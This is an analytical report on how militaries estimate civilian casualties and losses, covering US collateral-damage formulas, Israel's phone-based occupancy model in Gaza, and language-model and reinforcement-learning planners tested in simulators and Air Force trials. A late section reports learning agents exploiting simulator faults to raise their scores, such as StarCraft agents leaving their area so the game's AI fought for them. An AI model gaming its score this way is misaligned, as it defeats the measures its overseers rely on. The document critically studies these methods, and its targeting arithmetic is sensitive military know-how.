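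In levels 1 to 3, the radius is the distance at which a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, usually from fragments. It includes an allowance for errors in locating the target and delivering the weapon. The analysts who compile the tables combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if 90% of location errors fell within 6 metres and 90% of delivery errors within 8 metres, the allowance would be √(36 + 64) = 10 metres.

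The choice of fuse depends on where people are. A delayed fuse lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground or the target building absorbs most of the fragments, although the crater throws out debris. Setting off the warhead in the air does less damage to buildings but puts people outdoors at greater risk. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is building collapse. They must deal with known outdoor gatherings separately, at level 5.

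The level 5 calculation uses a table of population densities. Its rows are types of building, such as houses, schools, hospitals and restaurants, and its columns are day, night and special events. For each building in the danger area,

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor has only two values. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the weapon's radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. A two-storey house measuring 40 by 30 feet has 2,400 square feet of floor. If half of that, 1,200 square feet, is in the danger area, and the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, a factor of 1.0 gives an estimate of 1.2 × 5 = 6 casualties at night and 1.2 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 2. With a factor of 0.25, the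 night estimate falls to 1.5, which rounds up to 2. Moving the house a metre or so could therefore cut the night estimate from six casualties to two, although the danger to its occupants would presumably change much less.

The analyst then compares these figures with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit set in the rules for the operation. With a limit of two and a factor of 1.0, the result in the example would be "low", with the restriction "Day attack only". If the estimate exceeds the limit at every time of day, the strike needs the approval of the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority.

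The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to tell the commander their assumptions, and forbid them to present their estimate as a precise casualty count. But the standard summary gives a whole number with no range. It also omits choices that affect that number, such as whether the analyst based the calculation on the nearest civilian building or on the weakest one, which tends to give a higher figure.

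### The casualty limit

Numerical limits on expected civilian deaths date from the start of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001, a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone operations cell that day, told Defense Daily that commanders then sought numbers to settle such arguments in advance. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the administration relaxed the rules in late 2016. Larry Lewis, a researcher who has studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, says in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that it is logical to expect more civilian casualties when the limit is higher.

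A limit sends a decision to a higher commander, who may not examine it. Gersten recalled that whenever he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to do what he thought best. In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the limits from its doctrine, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, objected that the limits had made commanders think about civilians, and that civilian harm had been lower when the limits were lower.

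### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list many of the method's exclusions. Analysts assume that weapons work as designed. They leave out secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition going off, and people whose presence can't be predicted with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Leaving out passers-by matters a great deal. Reporting for The New York Times, Khan (2021) obtained the Pentagon's confidential reviews of civilian casualty reports. In more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was launched and were killed.

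Misidentified targets are probably a larger gap. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. Suppose a strike would kill all six people in a building, the attacker believes they are all fighters, and nobody else is nearby. The estimate of civilian deaths is zero. If there is a 10% chance that all six are civilians, the expected toll is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and 100 such strikes would kill about 60 civilians when none were forecast. In July 2016, US forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, and more than 120 villagers died.

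The method also covers little of what happens after the blast. Specialist agencies estimate casualties from flooding or toxic releases, but the worksheet has no line for people who fall ill because a strike cut off their water or electricity. *Civilian Casualties*, an essay by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently on a RAND study, reports that several thousand civilians who had survived months of fighting in the Syrian city of Raqqa had nowhere to get safe drinking water. Such a shortage may not result from any single strike, so a method that assesses strikes one by one would miss it.

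Many strikes never receive the full analysis. When time is short, a forward controller or aircrew can make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode". Khan reports that the overwhelming majority of strikes in the air campaign against Islamic State were planned within minutes or hours, and that officers were more likely to rely on an impromptu look at a video feed for these strikes.

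On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports from the investigation that planners had skipped even an informal estimate of civilian deaths because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused if he had. A full estimate would still have left out the planted explosives, but it might have led someone to ask who was in the building.

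### Counting the people in a house in Gaza

Population tables depend on old data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures. He later helped a US university develop tools that would use mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. The Israeli military used phone data in a similar way in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

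That afternoon, Israeli commanders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported these details from interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Eight months earlier, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, had described permissive casualty limits and an AI targeting system with little human oversight. Fortune (2024) noted that, according to Abraham's sources, some of the military's systems often misjudged how many other people were in the target's building.

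The Times investigation explains how such errors arose. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks across. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents thought to remain.

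Take a house with ten civilian residents before the war, in a sector where half the population seems to have left. The estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5, whatever has happened in that house:

| What the residents did | Estimate | Civilians present |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them left | 5 | 5 |
| All of them left | 5 | 0 |
| All of them stayed | 5 | 10 |
| All of them stayed and took in 15 displaced relatives | 5 | 25 |

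With 25 people inside, the house is over the limit of 20, but the estimate of five would have met even the limit of five that officers sometimes used in earlier wars.

These errors do not average out across strikes. If a sector of 100 houses had 1,000 residents before the war and has 500 now, the model estimates five people per house. If those 500 people have gathered in 20 houses, with 25 in each, the model's total is right, but its estimate for every occupied house is too low by a factor of five. An officer who wants to kill someone at home will choose one of the occupied houses. Even if no displaced relatives have moved in, evidence that the target is at home is also evidence that the family has not left.

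Three officers told the Times that the model ignored this tendency to cluster. Phone counts were also unreliable, because power cuts and network failures disconnected phones whose owners were still there. If 60% of a sector's residents remained but only half of their phones worked, the count would suggest that 30% remained, and the estimate for a house of ten would be three instead of six. A phone could also appear to be in a neighbouring sector. Hours often passed between the estimate and the strike, so the figures went out of date. In November 2023, the air force targeted a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked on him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

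Officers sometimes used better methods. They hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking targets. From November, senior US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts also urged more drone surveillance, but their colleagues did little or nothing about it for at least several weeks.

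The Israeli military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model. It acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods in an unprecedented conflict against an enemy that hides among civilians and in tunnels. It also said that AI was never more than the starting point for human checks, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units.

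Other organisations' findings are broadly consistent with the Times account. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a military tool that used phone tracking to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its figure for any comparable period elsewhere in the previous decade. The count does not distinguish the effect of bad estimates from that of the higher limit, because officers could have expected 15 deaths and still approved a strike they considered lawful.

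The limit also applied to each strike separately. On 8 October, commanders allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but they removed that cap two days later. Without it, even accurate estimates for single strikes would not have limited the total number of deaths. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks. From November 2023 it tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

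### Comparing estimates with deaths

No public study appears to have compared the US method's estimates, strike by strike, with the deaths investigators found on the ground. Lewis and a co-author wrote in *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article, that nobody had calibrated the formal process against real outcomes, although a Joint Staff study had called for this in 2010. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject, he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones.

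The closest substitutes compare official death counts with independent ones. Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 airstrikes in a sample area of northern Iraq, interviewing witnesses and military officers. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports that they found one strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The Pentagon's rate was therefore about one strike in 155.

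For her later investigation, Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon reviews of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible. Times reporters visited the sites of 60 of these and about three dozen others, as well as strike sites in Afghanistan. They found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. *From Aspiration to Action* (2024), by the US research organisation CNA, compares the official figure of about 1,300 civilian deaths in the whole war against Islamic State with an Airwars estimate of 8,000 to 13,000. The Airwars estimate is six to ten times the official figure, although Just Security cautions that independent estimates can be too high.

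These studies all test the military's counts after strikes, so they are only indirect evidence about its forecasts. When the limit for most targets was zero, a strike normally needed a forecast of zero civilian deaths to go ahead without higher approval. If most of the 103 strikes in Iraq met that condition, about a fifth of the forecasts were too low. Some of these errors probably come from selection. For example, when staff pick the plan with the lowest estimated losses, they are more likely to pick one whose estimate is too low.

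Measured results can also contradict assumptions about a weapon. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* reports that in Afghanistan in 2010–11, drone engagements were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as those by crewed aircraft, although US officials often presented drones as especially precise. CNA attributes this to problems in other parts of the targeting process that commanders had failed to recognise and correct.

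### Why a low count protects a bad model

A military that fails to detect most of the civilian deaths it causes can't use its own records to correct its estimates. Suppose the estimates for 100 strikes add up to 20 deaths, the strikes kill 100 civilians, and the military detects 16 of those deaths, about the share implied by the lower Airwars figure. An analyst who compares 20 with 16 will conclude that the method slightly overestimates deaths. Adjusting it to fit the records would cut future estimates by a fifth, when they should be five times as high. Just Security describes this as a "vicious cycle", in which low counts after strikes lead to low estimates before later ones.

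The two errors also tend to have the same cause. A drone camera that does not show a family inside a house before a strike usually cannot show their bodies under the rubble afterwards. The military may therefore be least likely to count the victims of the strikes with the worst forecasts. Khan found that reviewers regularly dismissed reports of casualties because the video showed no bodies, though the footage was often too short to be conclusive. In many cases the command that had approved the strike also reviewed it. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases she examined. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count dead civilians in Gaza, even when it reviewed a strike, which made it almost impossible to judge the accuracy of the occupancy model.

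The Pentagon says it does not test its software because civilian deaths have many causes, including the enemy's conduct, which makes statistics on the effect of one tool generally impractical. This is a fair objection to claims that DCiDE has saved a particular number of lives, but it does not rule out checking calibration, which needs only the forecast and the outcome for each strike. Lewis called such statistics practical and necessary, and blamed their absence on a lack of money and of anyone responsible for the work. He also told Khan that almost all his findings had been cut from a 2018 Pentagon-backed study of civilian deaths. *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (Lewis, 2024) argued to the British parliament that Britain could do more to avoid and acknowledge civilian casualties, despite its claim to do "everything possible".

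Calibration might also show that some estimates are too high, which would let commanders strike targets they now avoid. Lewis has warned that the US military tends to use greater precision to attack in city streets where it would once have held back, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. To find errors in either direction, investigators would have to visit a random sample of strike sites, including those where the video showed no bodies.

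## Language-model plans tested in combat simulators

CADET and the Swedish program build plans from rules and tables that their designers wrote in advance. A language model can write a plan from a description of the mission in ordinary language, and since 2024 researchers have tested such plans in combat simulators. The simulator, rather than the language model, estimates the losses, using its own combat rules and simulated enemy.

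### COA-GPT: from prompt to simulated battle

The US Army Research Laboratory built an early system of this kind, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It connected GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, to a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers did not retrain the model, so they had to put everything specific to the task in the prompt. One part of the prompt was the same for every mission. It contained an instruction to act as a commander's assistant, a template for the answer, and a few sentences of doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and flank attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks.

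The other part described the mission, which was to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The prompt gave the coordinates of four bridges and listed every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. A second version of COA-GPT, using GPT-4 Vision, also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

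The model returned a named plan, a short account of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. It could order a unit to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The template also required an explanation of why the plan was acceptable, meaning why the advantage gained justified the cost and risk. The model generated this explanation without any loss figures, because the plan had not yet been simulated.

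A commander would see the plan drawn on a map and type changes in ordinary language, and the model would rewrite the plan. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich replaced the commander's changes with two fixed instructions that they applied to every plan. The first sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's only aviation unit. The second sent only the scouts to one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. A person had therefore worked out some of the tactics, so any improvement after feedback reflects that person's judgment as well as the model's ability to follow instructions.

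In the game, 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy units. The designers had modified the game's pieces to resemble military units, so that a siege tank stood for an Abrams tank. Each friendly unit kept its first command until the battle ended. Whatever the plan, the enemy moved to fixed positions guarding the crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

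Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, and they attribute the spread in results to differences between the plans. The 50 runs for each version are therefore closer to five independent observations than to 50.

### The score and the losses

After each run, the program calculated

score = 10 × (units that crossed the river − units that retreated back over it + enemy units destroyed − own units lost).

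The comparison included a human expert, who played 15 games with mouse and keyboard, and agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. The agents came from an earlier study at the same laboratory, *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), which trained each one in about 112,000 simulated battles. To guide some of the agents, the researchers started them near the end of a battle that a human had played, then moved the start earlier as the agents improved.

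The loss figures below, including the human's, come from the 2022 study. Goecks and Waytowich show COA-GPT's losses only in charts, which they describe in words.

| Who commanded | Score | Own units lost | Enemy units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Highest | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| COA-GPT, best version | 3.4% below the human | More than the other methods | Similar to the learning agents |
| Guided learning agent, with map image | Below COA-GPT | 2.94 | 13.17 |
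| Guided learning agent, without image | Below COA-GPT | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| Unguided learning agent, with map image | Below COA-GPT | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| Unguided learning agent, without image | Below COA-GPT | 11.22 | 12.33 |

The ranking depends on the measure, with COA-GPT second on the score but last on its own losses. Even without feedback, the text-only version outscored every learning agent on average. The version with the image merely matched those agents until it received the two instructions.

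COA-GPT could lose more units than the human, destroy fewer enemies and still score almost as well because of the points for crossing the river. The highest possible score is 330, for getting all 16 units across and destroying all 17 enemies without loss, and 3.4% of that is about 11 points. Losing five more units than the human would by itself lower COA-GPT's score by 50 points. It must have made up most of the difference with points for crossing the bridges. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and is then lost adds ten points overall.

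The same reasoning applies to COA-GPT's lead over the learning agents. The two studies may also have scored crossings differently, which would mean their totals are not comparable. The 2024 paper describes ten points for each unit that crosses, while the 2022 paper describes ten points for the force crossing.

Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because it gave one order at the start, while the human and the learning agents could give new orders throughout. This is plausible, so the simulation may overstate the losses the same plan would lead to if competent officers adjusted it. But the enemy's passivity probably makes the losses look lower than they would be. Nobody has measured either effect, so the simulated losses are a poor guide to real ones.

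### Body counts, friction and the commander's decision

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, objects to the measures themselves. Gallitelli compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts that the Pentagon used to judge progress in Vietnam under Robert McNamara. Units inflated those counts to please their superiors, and the counts revealed little about the enemy's will to continue. In a later study, only 2% of American commanders considered them an effective measure. Gallitelli argues that choosing a plan for the enemy losses it causes could mean missing a manoeuvre that avoids unnecessary fighting, or winning the battle while harming civilians and losing the war. *WARBENCH* (2026), which describes a benchmark for language models in military decisions, also warns about rewarding casualties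 and captured ground.

The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair, because a simulator counts simulated deaths correctly, and COA-GPT's score subtracts friendly losses and rewards movement. But Gallitelli is right that a score omits whatever its designers did not include. In the 2022 study, for example, the best learning agent nearly matched the human's low losses but drove its tanks almost four times as far. Waytowich and colleagues noted that this could use more fuel, which the score did not count. The score also had no term for civilians, although the enemy in the scenario was occupying a city.

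Gallitelli's other objection concerns friction, Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents, delays and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. In the simulator, COA-GPT had the location of every enemy unit, and every friendly unit obeyed its order. He warns of "tactical overfitting", in which a plan fits the simulation so closely that it fails in reality. His proposed second version would allow for incomplete information, attach a range of uncertainty to each estimate and revise the plan as reports arrive. These changes would help account for friction but would not settle which consequences the estimates should count.

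The developers respond to concerns about such systems by saying that people still make the decision. In July 2026, Amar Marathe, who manages the COA-GPT program, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." Gallitelli accepts that the commander retains control, and he values that the system can produce many more options than a staff could.

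In the 2024 design, COA-GPT simulated a plan and reported its losses only after the commander had approved the plan. The commander chose between plans using a map and a summary, so the simulation could not affect that choice unless someone reopened the decision.

COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports about 10,000 participants, more than 90 technologies and concepts, and a live opposing force. By then, leaders could direct COA-GPT by drawing on a shared map, and researchers could swap its components. The Army said the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it announced no results on losses or on how the system's plans performed against the opposing force.

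Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in an April exercise to speed up mission analysis and orders. This gave its staff more time to wargame and let its battalions finish their defensive preparations 72 hours early. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not let the models develop courses of action because he thought they did not understand three-dimensional space, but he thought AI could test courses of action that people had written. This is one officer's judgment, made without a measured comparison, but it favours using software to check plans rather than write them.

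### IFPV: a simulated enemy that predicts the plan

A test is only as demanding as the enemy in it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tried to improve both the plan and the enemy. Their system, developed at Zhengzhou University in China, plans air attacks on a defended command centre. It divides the writing of a plan between several agents, programs with separate jobs:

- The Pathfinder looks for routes that reach the target while avoiding air defences.
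- The Analyst runs a quick simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.
- The Planner chooses a route and turns it into timed actions for bombers and fighters.
- The Validator checks the actions against fixed rules, such as ammunition limits, and returns any that break them to the Planner for repair.

The finished plan then runs in a two-dimensional simulator, where the aircraft follow it without changes. A weapon's chance of hitting falls with distance, and fighters can attack an air-defence unit to make it fire more slowly and less accurately temporarily. The defender uses a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on records from the same simulator to predict where the aircraft will go. The defender then moves its defences and assigns its fire based on those predictions. The training gave extra weight to the bombers,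 which matter most to the outcome.

After repeated runs, the system reports three measures. Mission success is the share of runs that destroy the command centre. Operational cost is a weighted sum of aircraft lost and ammunition used. Path deviation is the average distance between the aircraft's planned and simulated positions. The system combines them as

plan quality = λ₁ × success − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × scaled deviation,

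where the weights λ determine how much extra loss a higher chance of success can justify.

Huang and colleagues report that IFPV raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. Success rose 14 percentage points, from 72% to 86%, and aircraft lost per run fell from 2.28 to 1.33. If the 100 runs they specify for each method were independent, the gain in success is unlikely to be due to chance, although its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 25 points.

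The 41.7% reduction covers only aircraft, although the system's definition of cost includes ammunition. Missiles launched fell by 18%, from 12 to 9.8, so a combined figure would be between 18% and 42%. Huang and colleagues also used the weak enemy, a rule-based defender that made no predictions, to keep the enemy's behaviour steady while they changed the planner. The comparison therefore does not show whether IFPV would save as many aircraft against the predicting enemy.

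The third headline figure is a 31.8% increase in the "suppression rate", here the share of runs in which the plan fails, when the enemy is the predicting one rather than the rule-based one. This figure does not match the published tables. Averaging the rates in the tables gives an increase of about 8% for plans by four general-purpose language models and about 39% for a separate set of seven plans. The predicting enemy was generally harder to beat, but how much harder depended on the plans.

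### The same plans against different enemies

The most useful results in the IFPV study come from running the same models' plans against more than one enemy. The third enemy used GLM-5, a general language model without the special training. These are the results in the harder of two scenarios:

| Who wrote the plans | Simulated enemy | Successful runs | Own aircraft lost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
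| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rule-based | 55% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | 73% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Predicting | 51% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rule-based | 65% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-5 | 100% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Predicting | 53% | 1.63 |

For the Gemini plans, replacing the rule-based enemy with the predicting one barely changed the success rate but increased aircraft losses sevenfold. Staff who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the quality of the enemy hardly mattered. A plan's estimated losses depend on both the plan and the simulated enemy, so a report that gives the losses without describing the enemy leaves out one of the estimate's main assumptions.

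A more sophisticated simulated enemy is not always harder to beat. Both sets of plans succeeded more often when GLM-5 controlled the enemy than when simple rules did. The GLM-5 figures may come from very few runs, since they are consistent with as few as 15 for Gemini and six for DeepSeek. But Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the predicting enemy without the extra weight on bombers. One plan succeeded 90% of the time against that enemy, compared with 62% against an enemy that made no predictions, perhaps because decoys misled the predicting enemy. Planners therefore need evidence that a simulated enemy is hard to beat before they treat survival against it as reassuring.

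In a smaller test, experts ranked seven plans in nearly the same order as the simulator, swapping only the top two. A language model that scored the written plans placed four of the seven differently from the simulator. Huang and colleagues treat the simulator's order as the better one, but it has not been tested in a real operation.

### A British agent that learned to beat one plan

*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* describes software trained to win as Red, the enemy, unlike IFPV's defender, which learned to predict aircraft. Planners on the Blue side can use it to see how an opponent might defeat their plan. Chance, Pender and colleagues at the consultancy Frazer-Nash developed the software for the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

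In the main scenario, Blue armour protected by air defences advances on two bridges, and Red has to destroy the armour from the air before it captures the bridges. After 17,587 training episodes, each a complete simulated campaign, the learning agent won 91% of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27% for a plan written by a human user. In a second scenario, run in a more detailed commercial simulator, Red defended a stretch of coast against a Blue force that followed a fixed plan, and Red won 85% of the time. Training in this scenario worked best when the agent earned points for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for winning.

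Red's 91% win rate was against the Blue force the agent trained against. With 200 campaigns, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which covers only random variation between runs. Chance and colleagues report no test against a different Blue plan and leave generalisation to future work. If Blue moved its air defences or took another road, Red's win rate might stay near 91% or fall below the human's 27%. Training and testing took about 16 hours, so a staff could repeat the exercise for a new plan overnight, but probably not during a battle.

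The result can still help a Blue planner find weaknesses in a plan. The formula at the start of this report averages over enemy responses according to their likelihood, while the British agent searches for one response that is very bad for Blue. Such a response exposes a weakness in the plan, at least in that simulator, but the search may be too weak to find one. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in combat simulations often performs poorly as scenarios grow, so failing to find a winning response in a large operation would be weak evidence that none exists.

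Chance and colleagues also replayed the campaigns to see how Red won. Red's aircraft waited at the edge of the air defences' range until they could attack together, and its fighters protected a ground station that received satellite reports. The researchers acknowledge that a real commander might refuse the risks the agent took. The simulator leaves out morale, fatigue, maintenance and fuel, all of which could make waiting in the air less attractive.

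### How a search exploits errors in the simulator

A program that searches for a high score will use anything in the simulator that raises it, including bugs. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning agent that exploited a fault allowing armoured vehicles to cross impassable terrain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from across AI research. In one, agents playing StarCraft II left the area where they were supposed to control their units, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

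The agent can exploit a fault without recognising it. It tries many actions, and those that benefit from the fault score better, so training makes them more common. If a simulator wrongly lets tanks cross a marsh in which real tanks would sink, plans that use the marsh will avoid the defended road and show low losses. The search will favour these plans and recommend one that depends on the error in the map.

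Even when a simulator's errors are purely random, the lowest of several casualty estimates will be too low on average, and this bias grows as more plans are compared. Suppose that every available plan would actually cause 100 casualties, and that the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of three estimates will average about 92, the lowest of 100 about 75, and the lowest of 1,000 about 68.

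If the errors come from random events within each run, rerunning the chosen plan with new random numbers will remove most of the bias. Rerunning does not fix the marsh error, because every run contains the same mistake. Designers can block faults they foresee. Chance and colleagues, for example, penalised Red for leaving the scenario area and gave it no reward for trying to sail a ship onto land. To find faults the designers did not foresee, someone has to watch the chosen plan play out and check whether each step could really happen.

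COA-GPT was less exposed to this problem than the learning agents because it wrote its plans without receiving any simulator results. A program would lose this protection if it used simulated scores to revise a plan, as Huang and colleagues propose for future versions of IFPV. Staff could then test the final plan in a second simulator that was not used in the search, and use its estimate of losses instead of the first. This test would reveal the marsh if the second simulator had a correct map. But if both simulators calculated losses with the same poorly validated battle equations, similar estimates would be weak evidence of how many people would be lost.

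## The US Air Force trials of AI against human planners

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials that compared planning software with serving military personnel. It named them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft in flight and match them to targets. Each trial lasted two weeks and took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, so companies without access to secret networks could write software there and test it with its likely users.

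The Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each DASH trial covered one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

### DASH-1: what to do about a target

DASH-1, held in April 2025, focused on deciding what to do with something on the battlefield, such as whether to strike, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote tools for US and Canadian battle managers. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through a similar one with the new software.

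With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Much of that gain came from answering more problems, since the number of valid solutions per problem rose by less than half. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

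Everyone used the software second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from an easier second scenario. The Air Force could have separated these effects from the software's by giving half the crews the software first.

Raft, one of the companies, said in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions that the Air Force measured speed, accuracy, completeness and operator confidence. Raft reported a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations. None of these measures covers what would have happened after the response.

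### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons. Friendly aircraft had to enter enemy territory, bomb targets or shoot down enemy aircraft, and leave. For each target, the planner might need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Planners could also call on Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Several battle managers were unfamiliar with these. Developers from six companies and one Air Force team often sat beside the battle managers and revised their code between 45-minute runs.

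Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). By those figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director by then, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. The Air Force has not explained the difference. The lower figure is more useful to a commander if it includes the time people spent reading the recommendations and choosing between them.

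Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer who checked only the weapon's range and the aircraft's fuel would have missed this problem.

The Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Days later, Claude stressed the faulty plans and said that a person would have to check the software's output for the foreseeable future. Both accounts can be true, because people make faulty plans too. But software that makes more plans at the same error rate also makes more faulty ones. If 30% of plans are bad, a set of three contains about one bad plan on average, and a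 set of ten contains three.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH-3 in September 2025. The task was to turn a chosen target and weapon into a full course of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, jamming and timing. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

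Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, in January 2026, that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best tool. Ohlund said that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. These figures don't quite agree, since 90% less than 19 minutes is nearly two minutes.

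Ohlund qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants were also accustomed to classified networks with real performance data, but the trial used unclassified approximations.

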